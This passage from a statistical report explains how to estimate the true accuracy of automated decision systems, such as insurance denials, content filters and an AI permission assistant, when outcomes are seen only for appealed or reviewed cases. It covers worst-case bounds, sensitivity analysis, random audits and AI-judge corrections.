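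In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, the companies deny the alleged error rate. They also say they lack the information to respond about unidentified denials, and that the 90% allegation appears to refer to market-wide data.

No court has settled the question. In February 2025, a federal judge let the claims for breach of contract proceed (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*) but dismissed most of the others. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling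 Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets the trial-ready date at about December 6, 2027.

### Priest and Klein on which disputes reach trial

In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that trials are not a representative sample of legal disputes, because the two sides settle the cases whose outcome they can predict.

Suppose someone sues for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. The plaintiff thinks the claim has a 98% chance of winning, so a trial is worth $98,000 minus $15,000, and any offer above $83,000 is better than going to trial. The defendant thinks the claim has a 92% chance and expects a trial to cost $92,000 plus $15,000, so paying anything below $107,000 is better. They can settle for any amount between $83,000 and $107,000.

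If the evidence is close to the legal threshold, a small difference in how the two sides read it can produce very different predictions. The plaintiff might see a 70% chance of winning and refuse anything below $55,000, while the defendant sees a 35% chance and won't pay more than $50,000. No settlement satisfies both, so they go to trial. In general, with *p* as the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning and *r* as the defendant's, a trial follows when

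p − r > combined trial costs / amount at stake

Here the right-hand side is 30%, so only a large disagreement leads to trial.

Most trials therefore involve close cases, and we can expect plaintiffs to win roughly half of them, whatever share of all disputes they should win. Suppose that 1,000 disputes include 860 obvious wins for the plaintiff, 60 obvious losses, and 80 close cases, of which each side should win 40. Plaintiffs should win 90% of all these disputes, but if only the close cases reach trial, they win 50% of the trials. Another 1,000 disputes include 60 obvious wins for the plaintiff, 860 obvious losses, and 80 close cases, split in the same way. Plaintiffs should win only 10% of these disputes, but they again win 50% of the trials.

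The 50% result assumes, among other things, that both sides predict outcomes fairly accurately and have about the same amount at stake. A company that fears a damaging precedent, for instance, may settle its weaker cases and win most of those it takes to trial.

Later research supports the argument about selection better than it supports the 50% figure. Theodore Eisenberg tested the figure on US federal cases in 1990 and found that success rates at trial varied greatly by type of case and were often far from half. In 1996, Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller found that departures from 50% tended to go in the direction the theory predicts when its assumptions fail, such as when one side has more at stake. Steven Shavell showed in the same year that any success rate is possible if one side knows more than the other. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued in 2014 that trials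 can still be informative, because under the standard models a change in the law that favors plaintiffs should raise their success rate.

Medicare appeals don't fit this model neatly, because the insurer decides the first appeal. Overturning a denial at that point resembles settling a case the insurer expects to lose in front of the independent reviewer. Priest and Klein's argument would then apply to the cases the insurer refuses to concede, so a 95% overturn rate at the first stage doesn't contradict it.

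### Which denials people appeal

A patient considering an appeal faces a simpler choice than the two sides in a lawsuit. Appealing is worthwhile if the chance of success multiplied by the value of the treatment exceeds the value of the time and effort spent on the appeal. If the treatment is worth $10,000 to the patient and the appeal takes $2,000 worth of time and effort, the chance has to be above 20%. For a $500 device and $300 worth of time and effort, it has to be above 60%. Fewer people will appeal over the device, and those who do will have stronger cases.

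The traditional Medicare figures are consistent with this. People appealed only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of the appeals. Medicare Advantage shows a similar contrast. Insurers overturned 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. About a third of patients appealed these denials, according to Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. For skilled nursing facilities, only 18% appealed, and 95% of them succeeded.

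A low appeal rate doesn't always mean the appeals are strong. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and that insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the overturn rate stayed above 80%. If people had been appealing nearly all the clear errors in 2019, the additional appeals should have been noticeably weaker.

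Wrong denials can go uncontested for reasons unrelated to the strength of the patient's case. A patient may be too ill to appeal, may not know they can, or may assume that the insurer must be right. HHS OIG found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. If these residents also find it harder to appeal, uncontested denials will include many from the patients whom insurers turn down most often.

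The two kinds of selection can produce the same appeals record but lead to very different estimates of the error rate. In the example of 1,000 denials, suppose patients recognized the clearest errors and appealed those, so that only 5% of the 900 uncontested denials were wrong. Adding those 45 errors to the 80 denials that the insurer overturned gives an error rate of 12.5%. If instead the people who could not appeal had stronger cases than those who did, and 90% of the 900 denials were wrong, the error rate would be 89%.

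### Nobody appeals a wrong approval

Appeals provide no check on the 48.7 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers approved in full in 2024. InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* quotes one critic, Bond, who objects that the inspector general's 2026 reports ignore wide variations in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay.

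Traditional Medicare saved about $650 million over four years by requiring prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, KFF notes. The program did not reduce access to care or its quality, which suggests that Medicare had been paying for many trips that patients didn't need. A record of appeals would not have revealed this.

Scoring decisions by their appeals can lead a developer to build software that approves too much. Suppose an insurer replaces its system with one that approves every request. Denials, appeals and reversals fall to zero, and the adjusted agreement score rises to 100%, no matter how many of the new approvals are mistakes.

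### Automated content moderation

Online platforms use automated filters to remove posts that break the law or the platforms' rules. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms above a certain size to publish indicators of how accurate these filters are and how often they may be wrong. The Act does not specify a formula for these indicators, and the choice of formula can greatly change the result.

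Suppose a filter removes 100,000 posts in a month, users contest 4,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 1,000 posts. Dividing the restored posts by the contested removals gives an error rate of 25%. Dividing them by all removals gives 1%. If moderators then check 1,000 removals chosen at random and find that 80 were wrong, the estimated error rate for all removals is 8%.

If the platform makes its complaint form harder to find, the 1% figure will fall, and the 25% figure will rise if people with weaker complaints give up first. Neither change would affect the random sample.

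The Act also lets people contest something like a wrong approval. Someone who has reported a post as illegal can complain if the platform decides to leave it up. These complaints provide some evidence about harmful posts that the filter missed, but only those that someone saw, recognized as illegal and reported. A fraudulent advertisement that convinces everyone who sees it would generate no complaints until its victims discovered the fraud.

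## How far off can the score be?

The permission assistant's score of 86.9% on no-scenario requests has a margin of error of about 2 points, but only if the reviewed disagreements were a random sample. If we assume nothing about the unreviewed disagreements, the score could be anywhere from 72.0% to 99.2%. Groschupp and colleagues don't publish either range. Both are calculated here from their counts and percentages.

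### The margin of error

Participants sided with the assistant in 107 of the 195 no-scenario disagreements they reviewed, or 54.9%. For a random sample, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.549 × 0.451 / 195) = 0.07

The approval rate for all no-scenario disagreements would then probably be between 48% and 62%. Disagreements made up 29.02% of decisions, so the 7-point margin on the approval rate becomes a 2-point margin on the score, giving a range of 84.9% to 88.9%.

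An evaluator who wants the score to apply to people outside the study also has to allow for error in the initial agreement rate. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine as follows:

variance of s = (1 − a)² × variance of approval rate + (1 − approval rate)² × variance of a

The assistant's agreement with individual participants had a standard deviation of 13.88 points across all kinds of request. With 307 people, this gives *a* a margin of about 1.6 points, which widens the score's margin only from 2.0 to 2.1 points. Verdicts from the same person may also resemble each other. If this halved the information in the 195 verdicts, the score's margin would be about 3 points.

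### Assuming nothing about the unreviewed cases

Of the 10,472 no-scenario decisions, about 7,433 were agreed and 3,039 were disagreed. Nobody reviewed 2,844 of the disagreements. The score depends on how those would have turned out:

| Unreviewed disagreements | Decisions counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All go against the assistant | 7,540 | 72.0% |
| Split like the reviewed ones | 9,101 | 86.9% |
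| All go in its favour | 10,384 | 99.2% |

Manski (2026) explains the general method in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. The overall share of right decisions is an average of the share among cases with a known outcome and the share among cases without one, weighted by the size of each group. The evaluator knows everything in that average except the second share, which must be between 0 and 1. Setting that share to 0 and then to 1 gives the worst-case bounds. The distance between them equals the proportion of cases with no known outcome, which here is 2,844 in 10,472, or about 27 percentage points.

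Manski separates this problem, which econometricians call identification, from sampling error. If the study were ten times as large, with the same proportion of decisions reviewed, the margin of error on the score would shrink from 2.0 points to 0.6, but the worst-case bounds would still be 27 points apart.

Sometimes only one of the two bounds is informative. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Missed Fouls under Selective Review*, studied the NBA's published reports on refereeing at the end of close games. The league reviews every foul that the referees called, but lists uncalled incidents only if its reviewers consider them important. In 223 games, the reports listed 591 correctly called fouls and 170 missed ones, so referees had called 77.7% of the listed fouls. Any missed foul that the league left out would lower this share, so 77.7% is an upper bound, give or take about 3 points of sampling error.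 Guan and Zhou say the lower bound of 2.4%, which assumes that every uncalled moment of close contact was a foul, has no practical use.

An evaluator can find a similar upper bound for a permission assistant if reviewers check every refusal but check permissions only when owners complain. The bound is the largest share of unwanted requests that the assistant may have blocked.

### If some agreed decisions are wrong

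The range from 72.0% to 99.2% is still based on counting all 7,433 agreed decisions as right. That is reasonable if the standard is what participants want on reflection. By an outside standard, *c* was about 87% on sensitive requests and is unknown for no-scenario requests.

Each point that *c* falls below 100% lowers both bounds by 0.71 points. If *c* is 95%, the range is 68.5% to 95.6%, and if *c* is 87%, it is 62.8% to 89.9%. An evaluator who also assumes nothing about unreviewed agreed decisions can count only the decisions that participants explicitly approved. The lower bound is then at most 6%, even if every verdict on an agreed decision concerned a no-scenario request.

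### Why the data cannot show how cases were selected

An evaluator can't tell from the verdicts whether people were more likely to review a decision if it was right, because many combinations of decision quality and selection for review produce the same counts.

Take the owner's considered preference as the standard, so that *d* is the share of all 3,039 disagreements in which participants would have sided with the assistant. The study produced 107 such verdicts and 88 others. For any given *d*, the following review probabilities reproduce those counts exactly:

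- 107 / (3,039 × d) for disagreements in which the participant would side with the assistant
- 88 / (3,039 × (1 − d)) for the rest

| True *d* | Chance of review if the participant would side with the assistant | Chance of review otherwise | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 78.2% |
| 54.9% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 86.9% |
| 80% | 4.4% | 14.5% | 94.2% |

The formulas work for any *d* from 3.5% to 97.1%. Outside this range, one of the probabilities would have to exceed 100%. The limits correspond to the worst-case scores of 72.0% and 99.2%.

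*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that any model in which an unseen outcome affects whether it is missing has a counterpart that assumes data are missing at random and fits the observed data exactly as well. The counterpart keeps everything the original model implies about the observed data, but predicts the missing outcomes by treating those cases like all others with the same observed facts. A statistical test can therefore favour one explanation only if the evaluator has already accepted assumptions about how cases went missing.

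A survey of 2,074 people, taken about a month before Slovenia voted on independence from Yugoslavia, shows how much an estimate can depend on assumptions about missing answers. It was used to estimate how many people would turn out and vote yes, but many answered "don't know" to at least one question. The worst-case bounds were 69.4% and 90.4%. Nine models with different assumptions about the missing answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of the nine fitted the collected answers perfectly, but they did not all fill in the missing ones the same way.

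In the vote, the figure was 88.5%. Two estimates that assumed answers were missing at random had come close, at 88.3% and 89.2%, while an earlier model that did not assume this had given 78.2%. This is encouraging for the missing-at-random assumption in surveys, but only the vote showed that the assumption had worked. The result is weak evidence about AI users, who have a much more obvious reason to respond to some decisions than to others.

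### Trying a range of assumptions

Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between reporting a single score and reporting the worst case. The evaluator calculates true quality for several plausible values of *c* and *d*. For the no-scenario requests, the results are:

| | *d* = 55% | *d* = 40% | *d* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 100% | 86.9% | 82.6% | 78.2% |
| *c* = 95% | 83.4% | 79.0% | 74.7% |
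| *c* = 87% | 77.7% | 73.4% | 69.0% |

The top left cell is the published score. If a developer has promised a certain level of quality, the evaluator can also calculate the value of *d* at which the assistant would just meet it:

d = (required quality − ac) / (1 − a)

For a required quality of 80%, *d* must be at least 31% if every agreed decision is right, 43% if *c* is 95%, and 63% if *c* is 87%. In the last case, the assistant would miss the target even if the reviewed disagreements were typical of all disagreements, because participants sided with it in only 54.9% of the ones they reviewed.

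The evaluator then has to judge whether *d* could plausibly be that low. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) limit how much seen and unseen outcomes can differ among cases with the same recorded facts, then calculate the best and worst performance within that limit. They tested this on loan applications at an Australian bank, which learns whether someone repays only if that person takes out a loan. A credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The researchers calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for that gap to disappear, which they call the "breakdown" level.

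If every agreed decision is right, the permission assistant's score reaches 80% when approval in the unreviewed disagreements is about 29%, 25 points lower than in the reviewed ones. That gap would arise only if participants had reviewed the disagreements in which they sided with the assistant at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

In an extreme case of selection, the researchers would have shown participants only the assistant's refusals on no-scenario requests. Participants accepted refusals more readily than permissions. If the unreviewed cases had the study's overall approval rate for permissions, about 45%, the score would be 84.3%. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to have pushed the score below 80%. If the decisions are judged by an outside standard, mistakes that the assistant and its users share are a greater danger than selection.

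A comparison between two AI systems can be more robust than either system's score. Suppose assistant A blocked 90 unwanted requests and owners reported 10 that it had let through, while assistant B blocked 80 and owners reported 20. The apparent success rates are 90% and 80%. If owners reported only half of each assistant's misses, the true rates are 82% and 67%, and A still leads. By the formula Guan and Zhou use to compare groups of fouls, A loses its lead only if owners report its misses at less than 44% of the rate for B's.

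### Corrections for selection on unrecorded facts

Medical statisticians have developed methods for cases where doctors choose patients for a reference test partly based on unrecorded facts. The heart scan data from Arifin and Yusof, in which only 471 of 2,688 patients had an angiography, show the assumptions these methods require.

The data consist of six counts, one for each combination of scan result (positive or negative) and status (ill, healthy or unverified). Because the total is known, only five of the counts are independent. There are seven unknowns: the share of patients who are ill, the scan's sensitivity, its specificity, and the chance of an angiography for each of the four combinations of illness and scan result. The evaluator therefore has to get two more figures from somewhere else.

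In Zhou's method, the evaluator states two ratios, one for each scan result. Each ratio is how many times as likely ill patients with that result were to have an angiography as healthy patients with the same result. If both ratios are 1, estimated sensitivity is 81.9%, the same as the Begg and Greenes estimate. The estimate rises to about 90% if ill patients with a negative scan were twice as likely as healthy ones to have an angiography, and falls to 72% if they were half as likely. Since these ratios are usually unknown, researchers enter a range for each and report the resulting range of estimates.

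Andrzej Kosinski and Huiman Barnhart's method instead uses the data to estimate how patients were selected for angiography. It enters every unverified patient twice, once as ill and once as healthy, and weights each copy by its estimated probability. It then fits three regressions, which predict who is ill, who has a positive scan and who gets an angiography. It uses the results to update the weights and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

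Arifin and Yusof's 71.2% sensitivity comes from this method. The method also implies that 66% of patients with a positive scan were ill, compared with 46% under the Begg and Greenes correction. If so, among patients with a positive scan, doctors sent 21% of the ill ones for angiography and 47% of the healthy ones. That would be surprising for an invasive test, and is a good reason to doubt the model here. An evaluator who uses such a model on AI feedback should check what it implies about who gave the feedback.

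Bayesian methods fill in the missing information with a probability distribution for each unknown, based on expert judgement or earlier research. The range of possible scores reflects the uncertainty in those distributions, but an expert who is confident and wrong will produce a narrow range in the wrong place.

*A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003), also by Kosinski and Barnhart, finds every pair of sensitivity and specificity values consistent with the data, without choosing a model. They call this set the "test ignorance region". For the heart scan, sensitivity could be anywhere from 14% to almost 100%, and specificity from 3% to 84%.

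### Are worst-case bounds too wide to be useful?

In the 1950s, the statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), he abandoned them because they were often very conservative.

The permission study shows why someone might agree with him. The bounds would be 71.0% and 98.1% if participants had rejected the assistant's choice in all 195 reviewed disagreements, and 72.8% and 100% if they had approved it every time. An evaluator who publishes only the bounds therefore leaves out almost everything the participants said. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) makes a similar objection in economics, where two datasets can give the same bounds even though only one contains clear evidence of an effect. It recommends reporting the bounds together with the estimate that the data support.

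Manski replies that when the bounds are wide, researchers should accept weaker conclusions than they would like. Narrowing the bounds requires assumptions, and stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. He recommends starting with the bounds and then adding assumptions, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on each one.

Some of these assumptions are fairly mild. In one of his examples, the possible survival rates for three doctors' patients are 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. An evaluator could do something similar by randomly assigning phone owners to groups and inviting each group to review decisions in a different way. With large groups, *d* should be nearly the same in each, so it should fall within every group's range. Reviewing a random sample of the unreviewed cases would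 narrow the range more directly.

Wide bounds can also be enough to answer the question. In the Slovenian survey, even the lower bound of 69.4% meant a clear majority for independence among the people surveyed. Researchers who used only complete answers got 92.8%, which must be too high because the upper bound is 90.4%. They had dropped people who said they would stay at home, or that they opposed independence, but answered "don't know" to the other question.

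The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, but Liu and colleagues warn that measuring accuracy only on observed outcomes may mislead regulators. They show how to test whether any possible values of the missing outcomes would make an existing algorithm's trade-off between accuracy and fairness the best available. If none would, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both of the groups they compare and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A regulator could then prefer the alternative without knowing exactly how accurate either algorithm is.

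## How large a random audit is needed?

An evaluator can usually estimate an AI's true quality to within 3 or 4 percentage points by auditing about 400 randomly selected decisions. The sample must draw from both the agreed and the disagreed groups, and auditors must judge each decision by the reference standard. The evaluator then doesn't have to assume that agreed decisions are right or that the reviewed disagreements are typical.

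### Dividing the audit between the two groups

The evaluator sorts all decisions into an agreed group and a disagreed group. The share in the agreed group is the initial agreement rate, *a*. Auditors then judge a random sample from each group. The share of right decisions in each sample estimates *c* for the agreed group and *d* for the disagreed group. The estimate of true quality is q = ac + (1 − a)d.

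The FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests asks laboratories to recheck at least some agreed results. The variance of the estimate shows how many an evaluator needs. With n₁ audits of agreed decisions and n₂ of disagreed ones, it is

variance of q = a² × c(1 − c)/n₁ + (1 − a)² × d(1 − d)/n₂

For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when the evaluator divides the audits in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation:

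n₁ : n₂ = a√(c(1 − c)) : (1 − a)√(d(1 − d))

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. A larger group gets more checks because an error in its estimate shifts *q* further. A group whose decisions are nearly all right gets fewer because its samples differ little from one another.

On no-scenario requests in the permission study, *a* was 71% and participants sided with the assistant in 55% of the disagreements they reviewed. Suppose *d* really is 55% and *c* is 95%, so *q* is 83.4%. The standard deviations are 0.218 for agreed decisions and 0.497 for disagreed ones. Multiplying each by its group's share of all decisions gives 0.155 and 0.144, so about half of the audits should go to agreed decisions. Auditing 207 agreed and 193 disagreed decisions gives a 95% margin of error of 2.9 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 860 audits.

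If *c* is 99%, only a third of the audits should go to agreed decisions, and the margin for 400 audits falls to 2.1 points. The evaluator doesn't know *c* beforehand, but a wrong guess does little harm:

| Agreed decisions that are right (*c*) | Best number of agreed decisions among 400 audits | Margin with the best split | Margin with 200 from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 131 | 2.1 points | 2.2 points |
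| 95% | 207 | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 87% | 249 | 3.8 points | 3.9 points |

An equal split is therefore a sensible default. Sampling the groups separately is also worth the small effort. An evaluator who sampled from all decisions regardless of group, and simply reported the share that were right, would need about 620 audits to match the 2.9-point margin.

### When an audit finds no errors

Suppose auditors check 40 agreed decisions and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all agreed decisions is wrong, the chance of drawing 40 right ones is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is 7.2%. The variance formula for *c* doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because putting in 100% gives a standard deviation of zero.

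By the rule of three, if an audit of *n* decisions finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. To show that fewer than 1% of agreed decisions are wrong, auditors need about 300 checks without an error. After only 40 error-free checks, undetected shared mistakes could still lower *q* by 5 points.

In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), one AI model judged whether claims from automated code reviews were real, and a second model rechecked 40 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them. Kwon points out that the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7%, so the check was far too small to confirm error rates of around 0.5%. The 7% figure also covers only disagreement between the two models, which may make the same mistakes.

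The rule also assumes independent draws. In another of Kwon's results, none of 178 claims was wrong, but they came from only eight pieces of code, so Kwon does not treat the corresponding limit as an upper bound on the error rate. The same caution applies to an audit of 178 decisions made for eight phone owners.

### How lawyers check discarded documents

Lawyers have a similar problem in electronic discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant digital files. Software may sort a million documents and discard most of them as irrelevant. Nobody reads all the discarded documents, so the lawyers check a random sample and count the relevant ones the software missed. This is called an elusion test, and the share of relevant documents among all those discarded is the elusion rate.

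Suppose the review found 50,000 relevant documents and discarded 900,000 others. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 1%, which implies about 9,000 missed documents. The review therefore found 50,000 of about 59,000 relevant documents, or 85%. Allowing for sampling error, the figure is probably between 77% and 91%.

A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. If the review had found only 5,000 relevant documents, the same 1% would mean it had missed nearly two thirds of the total. Similarly, if unwanted requests are rare, an assistant may let most of them through even though only 1% of the requests it permits are unwanted.

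The group an evaluator samples from also limits which errors the audit can find. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (Eicher and da Silva, 2026) reviews research on student feedback. Two AI models separately screened titles and abstracts for the review, and a person settled their disagreements. One of the researchers also labelled a sample of 221 records from a pool of 1,105, which included 802 that the process had kept automatically. This sample can reveal irrelevant records that both models accepted. But the pool contained only records that the screening had at some point labelled for inclusion, so the sample can't reveal relevant records that both models rejected. Finding those would take an elusion test, which samples the rejected records.

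### Letting an AI judge score every decision

Human checks are expensive, so evaluators increasingly ask an AI model to judge the decisions. Its scores may be biased, but a random human sample can measure the bias. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two:

1. The AI judge scores every decision.
2. People judge a random sample of the same decisions.
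3. The evaluator subtracts the judge's average on that sample from the people's average.
4. The evaluator adds the difference to the judge's average for all decisions.

Suppose the AI judge approves 90% of 10,000 decisions, and people check 200 of them with these results:

| | Judge says right | Judge says wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say right | 160 | 6 | 166 |
| People say wrong | 22 | 12 | 34 |
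| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

People approve 83% of the sample and the judge approves 91%, so the judge's rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from the judge's overall approval rate of 90% gives a corrected estimate of 82%. This works even if the judge is inaccurate, because comparing its decisions with people's on the sample measures its bias, whatever the cause.

However, an inaccurate judge saves little human work. The 200 human verdicts alone give a margin of 5.2 points, and the correction reduces it only to 5.1. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores less weight when they track human verdicts poorly, and reduces the margin to 4.7. The gain is small even though the judge agrees with people in 86% of cases, because most decisions are right and the judge catches only 12 of the 34 wrong ones.

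The saving depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's verdicts. In a formula that Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends for planning, *n* human labels among *N* decisions are worth as much as this many human labels without a judge:

effective number = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

In the example, ρ² is 0.17, so the 200 labels are equivalent to about 240. Arawjo's simulations gave an average gain of about 1.5 times at a ρ² of 0.4 and about 2.3 times at 0.6. Arawjo advises against using the judge at all when ρ² is below 0.2.

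A very good AI judge can greatly reduce the number of human ratings needed. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates that if a judge with a ρ² of 0.7 rates 2,000 items, an evaluator needs 65 human ratings instead of 200. Unlimited AI ratings would lower that only to 60.

Few judges of a strong AI will be that good. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge's yes-or-no scores are correct no more often than the AI it evaluates, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The models in their experiments are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on them. An evaluator can expect a larger saving only where judging is easier than deciding, for instance because the judge has a rulebook that the AI lacked.

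The saving may be smallest on agreed decisions, because both the assistant and its user have already missed any mistake there, and an AI judge may well miss it too. The human sample would still correct the bias, but the judge would add little precision.

### Choosing decisions that the judge finds difficult

In active sampling, people are more likely to check some decisions than others, usually those the AI judge is least certain about. The evaluator starts with the judge's score for every decision. When a person checks a decision, the evaluator subtracts the judge's score from the person's verdict, divides the difference by the chance that the decision would be checked, and adds the result to the judge's score. A mistake by the judge that had a one-in-ten chance of being checked therefore counts ten times, to represent similar mistakes that nobody checked. The estimate is the average over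 all decisions.

The variance is lowest when the chance of checking a decision is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error. The two-group audit is a simple version of this that uses agreement between the AI and the person to gauge how uncertain a decision is.

The method can fail if the judge is confident and wrong. Suppose the judge is wrong about a decision that has a one-in-500 chance of being checked. Most audits will miss the mistake, but an audit that includes it will count it as 500 mistakes. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this problem in data from a survey after the 2020 US election. When they trained the prediction model on little data, choosing respondents by its uncertainty gave less precise estimates than choosing them uniformly. They propose mixing the two approaches, with more uniform selection when the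 uncertainty scores are unreliable. In their tests, the mixture was essentially never worse than either approach alone.

More elaborate selection doesn't always help. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu (2026) used eight datasets to test a method that chooses the next case after each new label. It usually beat an earlier active method that decides on cases in a fixed order, but it sometimes did worse than simpler methods, including uniform sampling. Kim's calculations also suggest modest gains. If a judge is excellent on one group of items (ρ² of 0.8) and poor on another (0.1), checking the groups at different rates saves up to 12.9% of human ratings. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it saves barely 2%.

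The price of a check matters too. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best rate of human checks when every decision has the same chance of one:

rate = √[(judge's cost / person's cost) × E / (V − E)]

Here *E* is the judge's mean squared error and *V* is the variance of people's verdicts. Suppose the judge costs one cent per decision and a person costs a dollar. The judge in the table was wrong in 28 of 200 cases, so *E* is 0.14, almost the same as *V* at 0.141. Under the rule, the evaluator should drop the judge and have people check everything in the sample. If the judge made half as many mistakes, people would need to check only one decision in ten.

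### When the correction misleads

The cases people review have to be chosen at random, and the evaluator can't also use them to improve the judge. Arawjo warns that even adjusting the judge's instructions after looking at a few disagreements makes the judge look less biased on the sample than it is elsewhere. Perfect agreement on a small sample is also misleading. If the judge agrees with people on all 30 cases, the method treats it as perfect, although by the rule of three it could still be wrong in about a tenth of cases. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the sample, with one mistake in each direction.

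*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with very small samples, PPI++ can do worse than ignoring the judge, because the evaluator has to estimate the judge's usefulness from the same few labels. For normally distributed scores, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared.

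Skipping the correction is riskier. In an example that Arawjo constructed, an AI judge compared two versions of a feedback tool. The judge favored long answers, although its agreement with the human ratings looked excellent. Its raw scores showed no real difference, with the version with shorter answers 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale. After correction with 15 human ratings per version, that version was 1.43 points ahead, close to the 1.5-point advantage built into the data.

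### Auditors who make mistakes

Suppose auditors approve 90% of right decisions and 5% of wrong ones. If 83.4% of decisions are right, the auditors would approve 75.9% of all decisions, and more audits wouldn't close the gap. The usual correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, has the same form as the one for override rates. Here it gives (0.759 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 83.4%.

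With the same 400 audits, the correction widens the margin of error from 2.9 to about 4.6 points. If the evaluator measured the 90% and 5% rates on 200 known cases each, uncertainty about those rates widens it further, to about 6 points. Better training for auditors may therefore help more than a larger audit.

The evaluator also has to assume that auditors are equally accurate on all decisions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this assumption when it uses the formula to correct an AI classifier. The researchers measured the classifier's accuracy on 164 pairs of items and applied the result to 65,704 pairs. In a two-group audit, auditors who know that the AI and the person agreed may be less inclined to object. If they overlooked half the shared mistakes in the earlier example, they would estimate *c* at 97.5% instead of 95%, and *q* would be almost 2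 points too high. The evaluator can reduce this risk by hiding both choices until the auditor has decided.

Error rates measured on one AI may not apply to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions. The denominator of the correction formula was 0.09 for one judge's verdicts on the first model and 0.38 for its verdicts on the second. Using a single correction for both models produced a confident result in favor of the less accurate one.

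If several auditors judge each decision, a majority vote can correct individual mistakes but not those that most of the auditors share. In Goldberg's example, judges look for pets in photographs, and most assume that a chicken can't be a pet. When auditors disagree because the standard is vague, averaging their verdicts hides the problem. The evaluator should clarify the standard or report a separate estimate for each interpretation of it.

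Auditors also need a reason to check carefully. An auditor who approves every agreed decision without reading it will be right 95% of the time if *c* is 95%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that when people label data with help from a highly reliable AI, paying them for accuracy gives them little reason to try. Planting some errors lets the evaluator pay auditors for finding mistakes.

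### When only the owner can judge

If the standard is the owner's considered preference, the owner has to do the audit. The evaluator can still randomly sample decisions where the owner and the assistant agreed and ones where they disagreed, then give the owner neutral facts about each request and ask them to decide again without seeing the assistant's choice.

Asking many owners about a few decisions each is better than asking a few owners about many. If 50 owners judge eight decisions each, and verdicts from the same owner have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.7 times (1 + 7 × 0.1) what it would be if all the verdicts were independent. This increases the margin for 400 audits from 2.9 to about 3.8 points.

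Owners who don't reply are a bigger problem than a small sample. If half of the sampled decisions get no reply, the worst-case bounds on *q* are 50 percentage points apart, however many owners the evaluator invited. An evaluator with a limited budget should spend it on reminding and paying a few hundred owners before inviting thousands.

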